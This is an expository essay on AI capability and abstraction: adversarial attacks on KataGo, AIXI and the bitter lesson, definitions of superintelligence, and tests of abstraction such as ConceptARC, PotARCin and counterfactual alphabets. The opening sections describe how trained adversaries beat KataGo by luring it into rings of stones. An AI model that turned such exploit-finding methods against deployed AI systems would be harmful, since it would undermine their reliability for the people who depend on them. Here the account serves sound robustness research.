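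The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the strict scoring rules of computer Go. A Go player might reasonably dismiss these wins as a technicality. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

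The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program. The new adversary, which amateurs can beat, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, surrounded the ring, and captured all of it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and it often changed that estimate only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits, the unpatched KataGo lost 97.3 per cent of the games. At ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, each move takes more than an hour on good home hardware, and KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

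The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary plays Go so badly that ordinary club players can beat it.

A person can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, which cites the Financial Times, he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with no computer help during play. Wang and colleagues report that he also won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones. A human professional given that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

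KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against a defended version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested whether simple defences would fix the problem. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had received much more of Wu's defensive training. They also put a copy through nine rounds in which defender and attacker trained against each other in turn, and built a strong Go program around a vision transformer in case the fault lay in the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use.

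All of these programs remained vulnerable to ring attacks, even with a great deal of search:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo before any defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo of May 2024, after training on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
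| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings and got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

These failures are evidence about what the programs had learned. In Go, a group of stones survives as long as the opponent can't fill all the empty points next to it. A beginner learns to count those points, and the same count applies when the group's two ends meet to form a ring. Tseng and colleagues found that changing the ring's size or the stones inside it made little difference to how hard the attack was for a person to stop. For the programs, a new variation could make the defence fail completely. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local procedure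 that fails on large groups. The vision transformer's losses show that convolution isn't the cause, although a transformer might learn a similarly local procedure.

Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, which doesn't exploit the rings it builds. Whatever the cause, KataGo seems to have learned a substitute for the concept of a safe group. The substitute works on almost every board that strong players produce but fails when the group closes into a ring.

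KataGo is still a strong player. Tseng and colleagues found that training a program against any particular attack took few resources compared with finding the attack, and even world-class human players have weaknesses. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo with a two-stone head start. Son quotes him in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

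But the reply defends KataGo's skill better than its understanding. Developers could patch each known attack, but new variations of the same idea kept working. A human champion who lost a ring of stones in one game would watch for rings in the next, while KataGo keeps playing the same way unless someone retrains it. It seems fair to call KataGo superhuman at ordinary Go, but the label describes its usual results and doesn't guarantee that it will beat every human opponent.

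### What unlimited computation would add

The blind spot would vanish if KataGo could examine every possible continuation. In a finite game with two players and no hidden information, a program can find perfect play by starting from the final positions, where the result is known, and working backwards. If $V(s)$ is the value of a position $s$ to the program, and $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, then

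$$V(s) = \max_a V(s_a) \text{ on the program's turn}, \qquad V(s) = \min_a V(s_a) \text{ on the opponent's turn}$$

The program picks its best move, assuming that its opponent will do the same. It uses no concept of rings, safe groups or good shape. Search can replace understanding entirely when the task is fixed and there is enough computation.

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, and a machine working at Deep Blue's speed would need more than $10^{156}$ years to visit each one. Even unlimited computation would make Deep Blue perfect only at chess. It still couldn't do other tasks, such as dividing a restaurant bill, because the procedure relies on people to supply every legal move and every final result.

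AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, puts the same unlimited resource into a different method. It doesn't assume that it knows its environment. It treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and revises those weights as observations come in. Then it chooses the plan with the highest expected reward across all the hypotheses that remain:

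$$w_\mu(h) \propto 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(h), \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\mu w_\mu(h)\, V_\mu^\pi(h)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, and $\mu(h)$ is the probability that environment $\mu$ would have produced the observations in $h$ in response to AIXI's actions. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. $V_\mu^\pi(h)$ is the reward AIXI could expect from now on if it followed plan $\pi$ in $\mu$.

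In the example of Go with changed rules, suppose one hypothesis is "standard Go for ever" and another is "standard Go for a thousand games, after which the first capture wins". If the second needs a program 15 bits longer, it starts with about 1/33,000 of the first one's weight and has almost no influence for a thousand games. Then game 1,001 ends at the first capture. The first hypothesis drops to zero weight because this result was impossible under it, and AIXI plans around the hypotheses that fit the new result without an engineer having to intervene.

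Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average across computable environments with these weights, although a specialist may beat it in a particular environment. They acknowledge that AIXI is incomputable. Algorithms that approximate it improve with more computation, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. Because the weights depend on the choice of reference machine, Leike and Hutter's objection to universal intelligence applies here too.

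Even so, the comparison separates the effect of computing power from the effect of the method. With unlimited computing power, backwards search masters one specified game, while AIXI can learn almost anything. More computing power makes a system more general only if its method works across environments.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation, above all search and learning, eventually win. In chess and Go, among other fields, researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while and then held them back. His conclusion seems to favour raw computing power.

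Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, and a method can use a lot of computation without being general, as a calculator does. Deep Blue fits his argument poorly, because its designers had filled it with knowledge from chess books and considered chip speed secondary. AlphaZero fits much better, because it did without the books, improved with practice, and used one method for three games.

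Genewein and colleagues take Sutton's argument seriously but point out that giving brute-force search more computation fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess. Progress has come mostly from searching more efficiently, using learned estimates and other shortcuts. For example, a delivery company looking for the shortest round trip through 20 towns has about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes to choose from. Adding one more town multiplies that number by 20, so a company that checks every route would need a computer 20 times faster to handle the extra delivery in the same time, and a shortcut that finds a nearly shortest route would help far more.

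The same is true of the figures people quote for AI's growing computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. They multiply factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for greater spending and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The largest factor comes from better methods but is counted as if it were additional hardware.

Language models are the best evidence for Sutton's argument. Their performance has often improved predictably as developers increased model size, data and computation together. Because text covers so many subjects, extra computation can widen what a language model can do, whereas KataGo's extra visits only improve its Go. But the method still matters, since DeepMind's Chinchilla model outperformed larger ones trained on too little data for their size.

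### Faster, more numerous or better

If computation can help produce a general system, it may eventually help produce one that is superhuman at nearly everything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that superintelligence might take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds, organised so well that together they vastly outperform any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, as people are smarter than other animals.

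Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could in time build the others, but he thought a quality superintelligence might solve problems that speed and numbers alone couldn't solve in practice. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had made the same point in 1993 when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years.

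*From AGI to ASI* sets a standard that doesn't depend on which of these forms a system takes. Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually every task and domain of human activity. They give the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, whom an ASI must reliably outperform in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This is much harder than beating the best individual in each field, which is roughly what the top level in Morris and colleagues' scheme requires.

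The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in principle meet any standard by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They preferred the comparison with experts, partly because the other standard might be far higher if people can use AI to extend their abilities.

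They list six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow with more or faster computation. Such systems can take in and produce information more quickly, speed up their internal processing, and have far larger working memories. Developers can move them to better computers and copy them exactly, including everything they have learned. The copies can also share what they learn almost instantly. A company that hires 1,000 human engineers has to train each of them, whereas a developer could copy one experienced digital engineer 1,000 times in an afternoon.

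Most of these advantages correspond to Bostrom's speed and collective forms. None of them is directly an ability to have better ideas, although a larger working memory might help. Genewein and colleagues mention Neil Lawrence's argument that fast communication could even be a drawback. People communicate slowly compared with how much goes on in their heads, so they have to form compact models of the world and of each other. A machine that exchanges information very quickly has less need for such models.

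The report discusses a related hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, that an "abstraction barrier" may prevent systems trained on human writing from forming fundamentally new concepts from raw experience. In the report's thought experiment, developers train a modern model on the usual amount of text, but all the scientific knowledge in it predates Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could develop general relativity from that text. If they are right, each system might stay near the human level at forming new concepts, and anything superhuman about it would come from speed and memory.

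Nobody has run that experiment, and it would be a hard test to pass, since no individual person got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity. The report lists recent AI work in research mathematics, including a single batch of hundreds of manuscripts, many of which a proof-checking program could verify. Those results make it hard to argue that current models only repeat what people have written, but they don't refute Lerchner, because a new proof may use only familiar concepts.

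### Should a million fast copies count?

Suppose developers have a system at the human level and run a million copies of it, each much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would be the step from AGI to ASI, even though each copy would still be at the human level. They also say that running more copies doesn't make any individual model more intelligent. This is consistent with their first claim, which is about the group as a whole.

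The number of AI workers probably wouldn't be the obstacle. If the standard is 20,000 experts working for ten years, or 200,000 years of expert work, developers would need 20,000 copies running at ten times human speed to do it in one year. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for each one they run today.

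That arithmetic assumes the copies are as good as the experts. A group of 20,000 median adults can't do the work of a competent structural engineer unless some of them can learn the subject. The arithmetic also assumes that the work can be divided among the copies. Translating a library can be, since each copy can take a book, but a proof may not be if it depends on one person seeing a connection between two distant fields.

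Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they are identical copies that fail on the same questions, the vote will be right 60 per cent of the time, however many copies there are. Similarly, a million identical copies of KataGo voting on each move would still build the same vulnerable ring of stones. Developers can give copies different instructions or training, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of similar language models gains from working together.

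Speed has a limit too, because parts of many projects happen in the physical world. If a fraction $f$ of a project's time is thinking, and a system thinks $s$ times faster than people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a research team spends 80 per cent of its time thinking and 20 per cent waiting for cells to grow. A system that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the project only about five times faster, which is short of the tenfold margin that Genewein and colleagues suggest. It could finish sooner if it needed fewer experiments, but that would require better judgement as well as speed. In pure mathematics, which involves little waiting, the system would keep nearly all of its thousandfold advantage.

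A human-level system that runs faster or in many copies should count as superintelligent if the group beats the named human standard across nearly all tasks. A purchaser cares about what the group can do and has no reason to rate it lower because each member is only human-level. But the developers would have to demonstrate the result, since multiplying the number of copies by their speed doesn't establish it. By Chollet's definition, the group might well not qualify, because copying a system doesn't reduce the experience it needs to learn something new.

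### Measuring ability above the best human

Once a system beats every person at a task, its win rate against people stops being informative. A Go program that wins 100 games out of 100 might win 99 per cent of games in the long run, or it might never lose. Shin's match with KataGo avoided this problem by giving Shin a head start. Two stones were worth about 18 points, and Shin thought three would make him the favourite. Some analysts had suggested he might need as many as six.

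Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). This suggests that KataGo's advantage over the best human is about two stones. But three games are a very small sample. A player with a 30 per cent chance of winning each game would still win at least two of three about 22 per cent of the time. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with the same two-stone head start.

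The figure also applies only to the conditions of the match. KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations within its 20-second time limit, and a longer limit might have widened the gap. Shin had spent months studying the program. Human players had also improved. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if people hadn't spent ten years learning from Go programs.

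Another option is to rank machines above the best human by comparing them with each other. If program A usually beats the champion and program B usually beats A, then B appears to be further above the human level. Wang and colleagues showed that this inference can fail. Their adversary beat a program that beats professionals, so it would have looked like the strongest player in the world, but it lost to amateurs. The ranking needs opponents with varied styles, including some people.

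In fields without opponents, testers can use problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. If a system proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, and a proof-checking program accepts every step, the system has surpassed the human record on that theorem. The proof doesn't show by how much, and the method works only where answers are easy to check.

The standard in *From AGI to ASI* is even harder to test, because nobody will hire 20,000 experts for ten years as a control group. A tester could choose a problem that a whole field worked on between 2010 and 2020 and compare the machine's solution with theirs, but later writing in the machine's training data may contain the answer. Genewein and colleagues list evaluation as a possible bottleneck on the way to ASI, since developers have no fast, general measure that works above the human level. Go players can measure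 a head start in points, but economic advice has no such scale. If a machine gave a government better advice than its whole treasury could, officials might find out only years later, from the policy's results.

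## Testing whether a system has abstracted an idea

Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness only when they trained an attacker to find boards on which KataGo's substitute for a safe group failed. A tester can look for the same kind of weakness with a much smaller problem. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? The expected answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. But several rules fit the example, and two of the rules below give the expected answer.

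| Rule that fits the example | Answer for i j k l | Answer for p q r s t |
|---|---|---|
| Move the last letter on one place | i j k m | p q r s u |
| Move the fourth letter on one place | i j k m | p q r t t |
| Change the last letter to e | i j k e | p q r s e |
| Change every d to e | i j k l | p q r s t |

A system that answers "i j k m" may have the idea of a last letter or only the idea of a fourth letter. The tester needs a string of a different length to find out which.

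A system has abstracted a rule to the extent that its answers stay right when the details change, and change correctly when the rule does. In *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, Kim and Kim (2026) call changes to the details concept-preserving interventions and changes to the rule concept-changing interventions. They want testers to use both, because a program that always replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet would pass every test that keeps that rule the same. They also say that the part of the answer that changes should be the part the tester's alteration affects, and that similar alterations should have similar effects across many puzzles, since a single change could be luck.

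If the answers are still inconclusive, the tester can restate the puzzle in unfamiliar terms, ask the system to state the rule, or examine what it has learned internally.

### Changing the surface, then the rule

A tester can change the surface of the letter puzzle by using other letters, capitals or longer strings. The last letter should still move forward one place in the alphabet.

Grid puzzles leave more room for variation. In Chollet's ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) built a simpler set around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each idea has ten puzzles with three test grids apiece, so a solver has to use it in many settings. People did substantially better than the programs of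 2023, but that gap has closed for puzzles in text form, where numbers stand for the colours. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved 77 per cent of the test grids, while people solved 73 per cent.

Three test grids per puzzle aren't many, and an average score may not show whether a system solves a puzzle reliably. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind, with ten test grids each. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent.

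If the model had had a 63 per cent chance on every grid, it would have completed all ten about 1 per cent of the time. It did so for 23 per cent of the puzzles, which suggests that it had a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others. Faulty puzzles probably don't explain the failures, because the researchers checked each puzzle by hand, and for 69 per cent of them at least one of the models solved each of the ten grids. But the comparison is only between models, and people filling in ten fiddly grids would also make mistakes.

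The scores also varied with the idea. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83 per cent of the grids about finding a centre, but only 36 per cent of those about "same and different" and 33 per cent of those about counting. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that displaying counts as coloured stripes laid over the grid may have made the counting puzzles harder.

Another of their experiments suggests where partial rules come from. They trained a small model from scratch on the three worked examples in each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, the figure rose to 58 per cent. Extra examples can rule out a shortcut, just as one five-letter example would rule out the fourth-letter rule in the table.

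A different test keeps the surface and changes the rule. In the letter puzzle, the tester can start from "b c d e" both times. In one version, the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet to give "b c d f", so "j k l m" should become "j k l n". In the other, the first letter moves back one place to give "a c d e", so "j k l m" should become "i k l m".

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a test of open models on three-letter versions of these two rules, with 500 prompts for each combination of rule and number of examples. After two examples, the models largely solved the puzzles in which the last letter moved forward in the alphabet, but they did worse when the first letter moved back. Gemma, a Google model, got the first letter right only 24 per cent of the time, although it copied the unchanged third letter correctly every time. It may have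 missed the change of rule, or recognised the rule but been bad at going backwards through the alphabet. A tester could tell these explanations apart by asking directly which letter comes before "j".

### Using an unfamiliar alphabet

A system may have seen so many alphabetical lists that it can continue one without any general idea of "the next item". A counterfactual task changes a familiar fact but keeps the required reasoning the same, so having seen those lists no longer helps. For the letter puzzle, the tester supplies a made-up alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n j r". If "x y l k" becomes "x y l w", then "f z t n" should become "f z t j", because "j" follows "n" in the new order. A system that relied on the usual alphabet would answer "f z t o".

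Researchers used this kind of puzzle in a dispute about early language models. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve letter-string and other analogies about as well as people, without training on the task. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet and added puzzles in which a letter moves two places, and GPT-3 did worse on these versions.

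Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the difficulty more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of place, or replaced the letters with symbols. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports their overall results as an average of 75 per cent for 136 people, 49 per cent for GPT-3, 35 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 45 per cent for GPT-4. To check whether the models understood the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell also asked them which letter came next or before, and the models were usually right.

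*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar weakness in puzzles where the solver fills the blank in a three-by-three grid of digits. Moving the blank away from the bottom right corner made little difference to people's performance but hurt the models' performance.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models' problem was counting. Solving a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet requires finding each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at that. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than the people they tested. When the researchers let it write and run code, without telling it what to use the code for, it used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people.

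That is good evidence that GPT-4 could form the analogy, but it doesn't show that difficulty with counting caused the earlier failures. Without code, GPT-4 was told to answer with no explanation, whereas with code it usually worked through the problem at length, so either the code or the extra reasoning could have produced the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell's check is also some evidence against the counting explanation, since the models could find the next letter when that was the whole question. But it doesn't refute that explanation, because an analogy requires several such look-ups while the solver is still working out the rule.

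The results in this dispute come from models released between 2020 and 2023 and shouldn't be used to judge later ones. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026 on shuffled alphabets. Those models typically reason before they answer and can run code, which is what brought GPT-4 up to the human level, so the old failure is unlikely to have survived in the same form. The method is still useful, because a tester can invent a new alphabet in a minute and be fairly confident that nobody has published the answers.

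### Asking for the rule

When a system answers "i j k m", a tester can also ask which rule it used. If the rule it gives is that the fourth letter moves forward one place in the alphabet, it got the right answer without using the intended idea.

In 2025, Beger and colleagues gave ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked them to state a rule along with each finished grid. They sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. They also had rules from people who had solved the same puzzles.

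In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated it correctly. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by their numbers and chose the second, or the only one if there was just one. Under ordinary scoring, this would count as evidence that Claude had the idea of a middle, because its rule happened to give the right answer.

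When the puzzles were in text form and o3 could run code, about 27 per cent of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, about 19 per cent for Claude and about 7 per cent for people. The models' rules referred more often to cells, rows and numbers, and less often to objects and shapes, than people's rules did.

These figures depend on human judgement and on whether the stated rules reflect how the models found their answers. Four people who sorted the same sample of rules agreed about 85 per cent of the time, on average. The rule and the grid matched in more than 90 per cent of the cases that the team examined, which makes the rules reasonable evidence but doesn't show that they caused the answers. When each model tried a sample of puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only a little over half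 the cases. The figures are therefore a safer guide to how often a model uses unintended rules than to whether it uses one for a particular puzzle.

A rule is more convincing if the system can use it in several ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, added five tasks to each of 400 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the original ARC set. For the letter puzzle, the equivalent tasks would be:

- writing a program that carries out the rule
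- judging whether given pairs follow it, for example "p q r s" and "p q r u"
- inventing a new pair that follows it
- repairing a pair that breaks it
- working backwards from "m n o q" to "m n o p"

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all released before GPT-6 Astra, produced the correct grid for 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles. These three models and two others passed all five extra tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models passed all five on 1 to 8 per cent. The extra tasks also changed the rankings. Kimi K2.5 produced the correct grid least often, for 63 per cent of the puzzles, but passed all five tasks about as often as Claude.

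Some of that drop is expected from chance alone, because a solver with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each of five tasks would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. To account for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and compared two ways of asking five more questions. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while repeating one task five times did so in 20.2 per cent. Most of the failures therefore looked like general unreliability. Without the task of inventing new pairs, the difference almost disappeared (15.0 against 14.4 per cent).

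The PotARCin paper also reports that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model wrote a correct program but got one of the other tasks wrong, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21 per cent of the time on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The model also did each task in a new conversation and had to work out the rule again, so it may sometimes have found a different one.

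That would explain why the rules and grids agreed so closely in the 2025 study, where the models produced them together. A tester who wants to know whether a system can apply a rule it has found should ask for the rule and the grid in one conversation. Asking for them in separate conversations tests how reliably the system finds the rule.

### Examining what the system has learned

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can check whether it represents puzzles with the same rule similarly. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's internal state just after it had read the examples in each puzzle. They compared the state for a reference puzzle with the states for two others, one that required the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and one that required a different action. At the layer where the effect was strongest, the state for the same-action puzzle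 was closer to the reference 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The figure fell only to 72 per cent for puzzles whose grids looked similar, so the model doesn't seem to group puzzles mainly by appearance. It grouped them less strongly by ConceptARC's ideas, such as "inside and outside", for which the figure was 64.5 per cent at the same layer. The model had apparently formed some abstractions, but not quite the ones the test's designers had in mind.

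Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the model uses these groupings to solve the puzzles. To test that, researchers can alter the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses pairs of letter puzzles that start with the same letters but follow different rules, and copies internal activity from one to the other. If activity from a "last letter moves on" puzzle made the model change the last letter in a "first letter moves back" puzzle, the copied activity would be helping to represent the rule.

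Another method is to give the system a few examples of a related task and test whether it can learn the task from them. For the letter puzzle, the new task might be to label strings "yes" if they are in alphabetical order and "no" otherwise. A system that has learned the order of the alphabet should label new strings correctly after very few examples.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this approach to find out whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the law behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicts where the planet will go but not why. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to other problems. The force $F$ between a planet and the sun depends on their masses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the distance $r$ between them:

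$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant.

The researchers trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems, each represented as a sequence of positions. It predicted orbits in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using the correct force at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

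In a larger version of the experiment, the researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for the forces the model predicted in each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in all five samples. This showed that the force task was possible and that the software could find the law when the predictions followed it.

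The same study suggests why a model can predict well without learning the underlying idea. Vafa and colleagues trained models on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, and nearly all the moves the models predicted were legal. When they then trained one model to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The model had originally been trained only to predict moves, and distinguishing boards with the same legal moves would have done little to improve its predictions.

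But the training helped with other tasks. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to tell which colour had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy after training on Othello moves, compared with 75 per cent without that training. It had learned something reusable about the board, even if not the whole board.

Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the orbit test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. Their training data included plenty of physics, so they probably failed to recognise that Newton's law applied or to carry out the calculations. The test covered only five solar systems and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

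Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the original failure to the way the orbit model received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The symbols didn't indicate which intervals were next to each other, so the model had to learn this in training. Even after training, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The model therefore lacked the accurate distances it needed to work out the gravitational force.

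Liu and colleagues gave a similar model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors to its training data so that it would learn to cope with its own mistakes. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. It formed an internal representation of Newton's forces only when they also restricted it to the most recent positions, since with a long history it could continue the curve without representing the forces.

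This answers the claim that such networks can't learn Newton's law from orbits, though the researchers already knew the law and could choose changes that suited it. It also supports Vafa and colleagues' broader point that you can't tell from good predictions whether a model has learned ellipses or forces, since both can predict where a planet goes next.

### Right idea, wrong answer

The orbit model's distorted map is an example of a more general problem. A system can appear to lack an idea when it has only misread the question or failed to present its answer properly. Suppose a tester shows the letter puzzle as a picture, in a typeface where a small "l" looks like a capital "I". A system that reads "i j k I" may answer "i j k J", applying the rule correctly to the wrong letter.

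AI models can do much worse on the same puzzles when they are given pictures instead of text. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4V, which could see images, did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text version of GPT-4. Two years later, Beger and colleagues found the same gap, with o3 scoring 77 per cent on text and 6 per cent on pictures. The models often misjudged the size of the grid.

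The rules they gave were better than their answers. When they could run code, which helped them analyse the pictures, the results were:

| Model, with pictures and code | Puzzles with the intended rule | Puzzles with the correct grid |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5% | 5.8% |

Gemini found the intended idea about four times as often as it produced the right grid. The same test can therefore overestimate abstraction when the puzzles are text and underestimate it when they are pictures.

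A tester can guard against this by checking the other steps separately. Asking the system to copy the test grid before solving it shows whether it can see the grid. If it can't copy the grid, its puzzle score shouldn't count against its ability to abstract. Similarly, asking for the next letter in a made-up alphabet shows whether the system can use the list. The tester should also record badly formatted answers separately from wrong ones, since a missing bracket in an otherwise correct grid isn't evidence of whether the system had the idea.

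### People take shortcuts too

People also use shortcuts, so they too would fail a test that requires the intended rule every time. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, 46 per cent of GPT-4's errors followed a less abstract rule that still fitted the example, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. In the made-up alphabet, such an error might be changing the last letter to "w" because that happened in the example.

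ConceptARC's human figures are also less certain than they look. About 7 per cent of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but the researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19 per cent, often because people's explanations were unclear or unhelpful. If all of those people had used shortcuts, the human figure would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than the published one. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models received grids of numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people given the numbers might have used some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this.

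Given this objection, a single shortcut isn't enough to show that a system can't abstract. A tester should compare how often people and machines use shortcuts on the same puzzles, presented in the same form. But similar rates wouldn't mean that their shortcuts were equally safe. Beger and colleagues designed PotARCin around an argument by Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) that a test made for people detects the misunderstandings people usually have. A machine may misunderstand in ways that the test's designers didn't think to check.

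Gemini's rule for removing two objects broke ties between shapes of equal size by using the numbers that stood for their colours, which the puzzle's designers had assigned arbitrarily. If someone renumbered the colours, the rule could select different objects, although a person looking at the picture would see no change.

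## Deciding whether an environment is new

Go teachers introduce beginners to the rules with capture Go, a version of the game in which the first capture wins. It would be new to AlphaGo, which only played the standard game, but not to the teachers, and probably not to a language model, whose training text is likely to include some of their lesson plans. Before deciding whether an environment is new, a judge has to settle whose experience counts and which features of the environment matter.

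### New to whom, and in what respect

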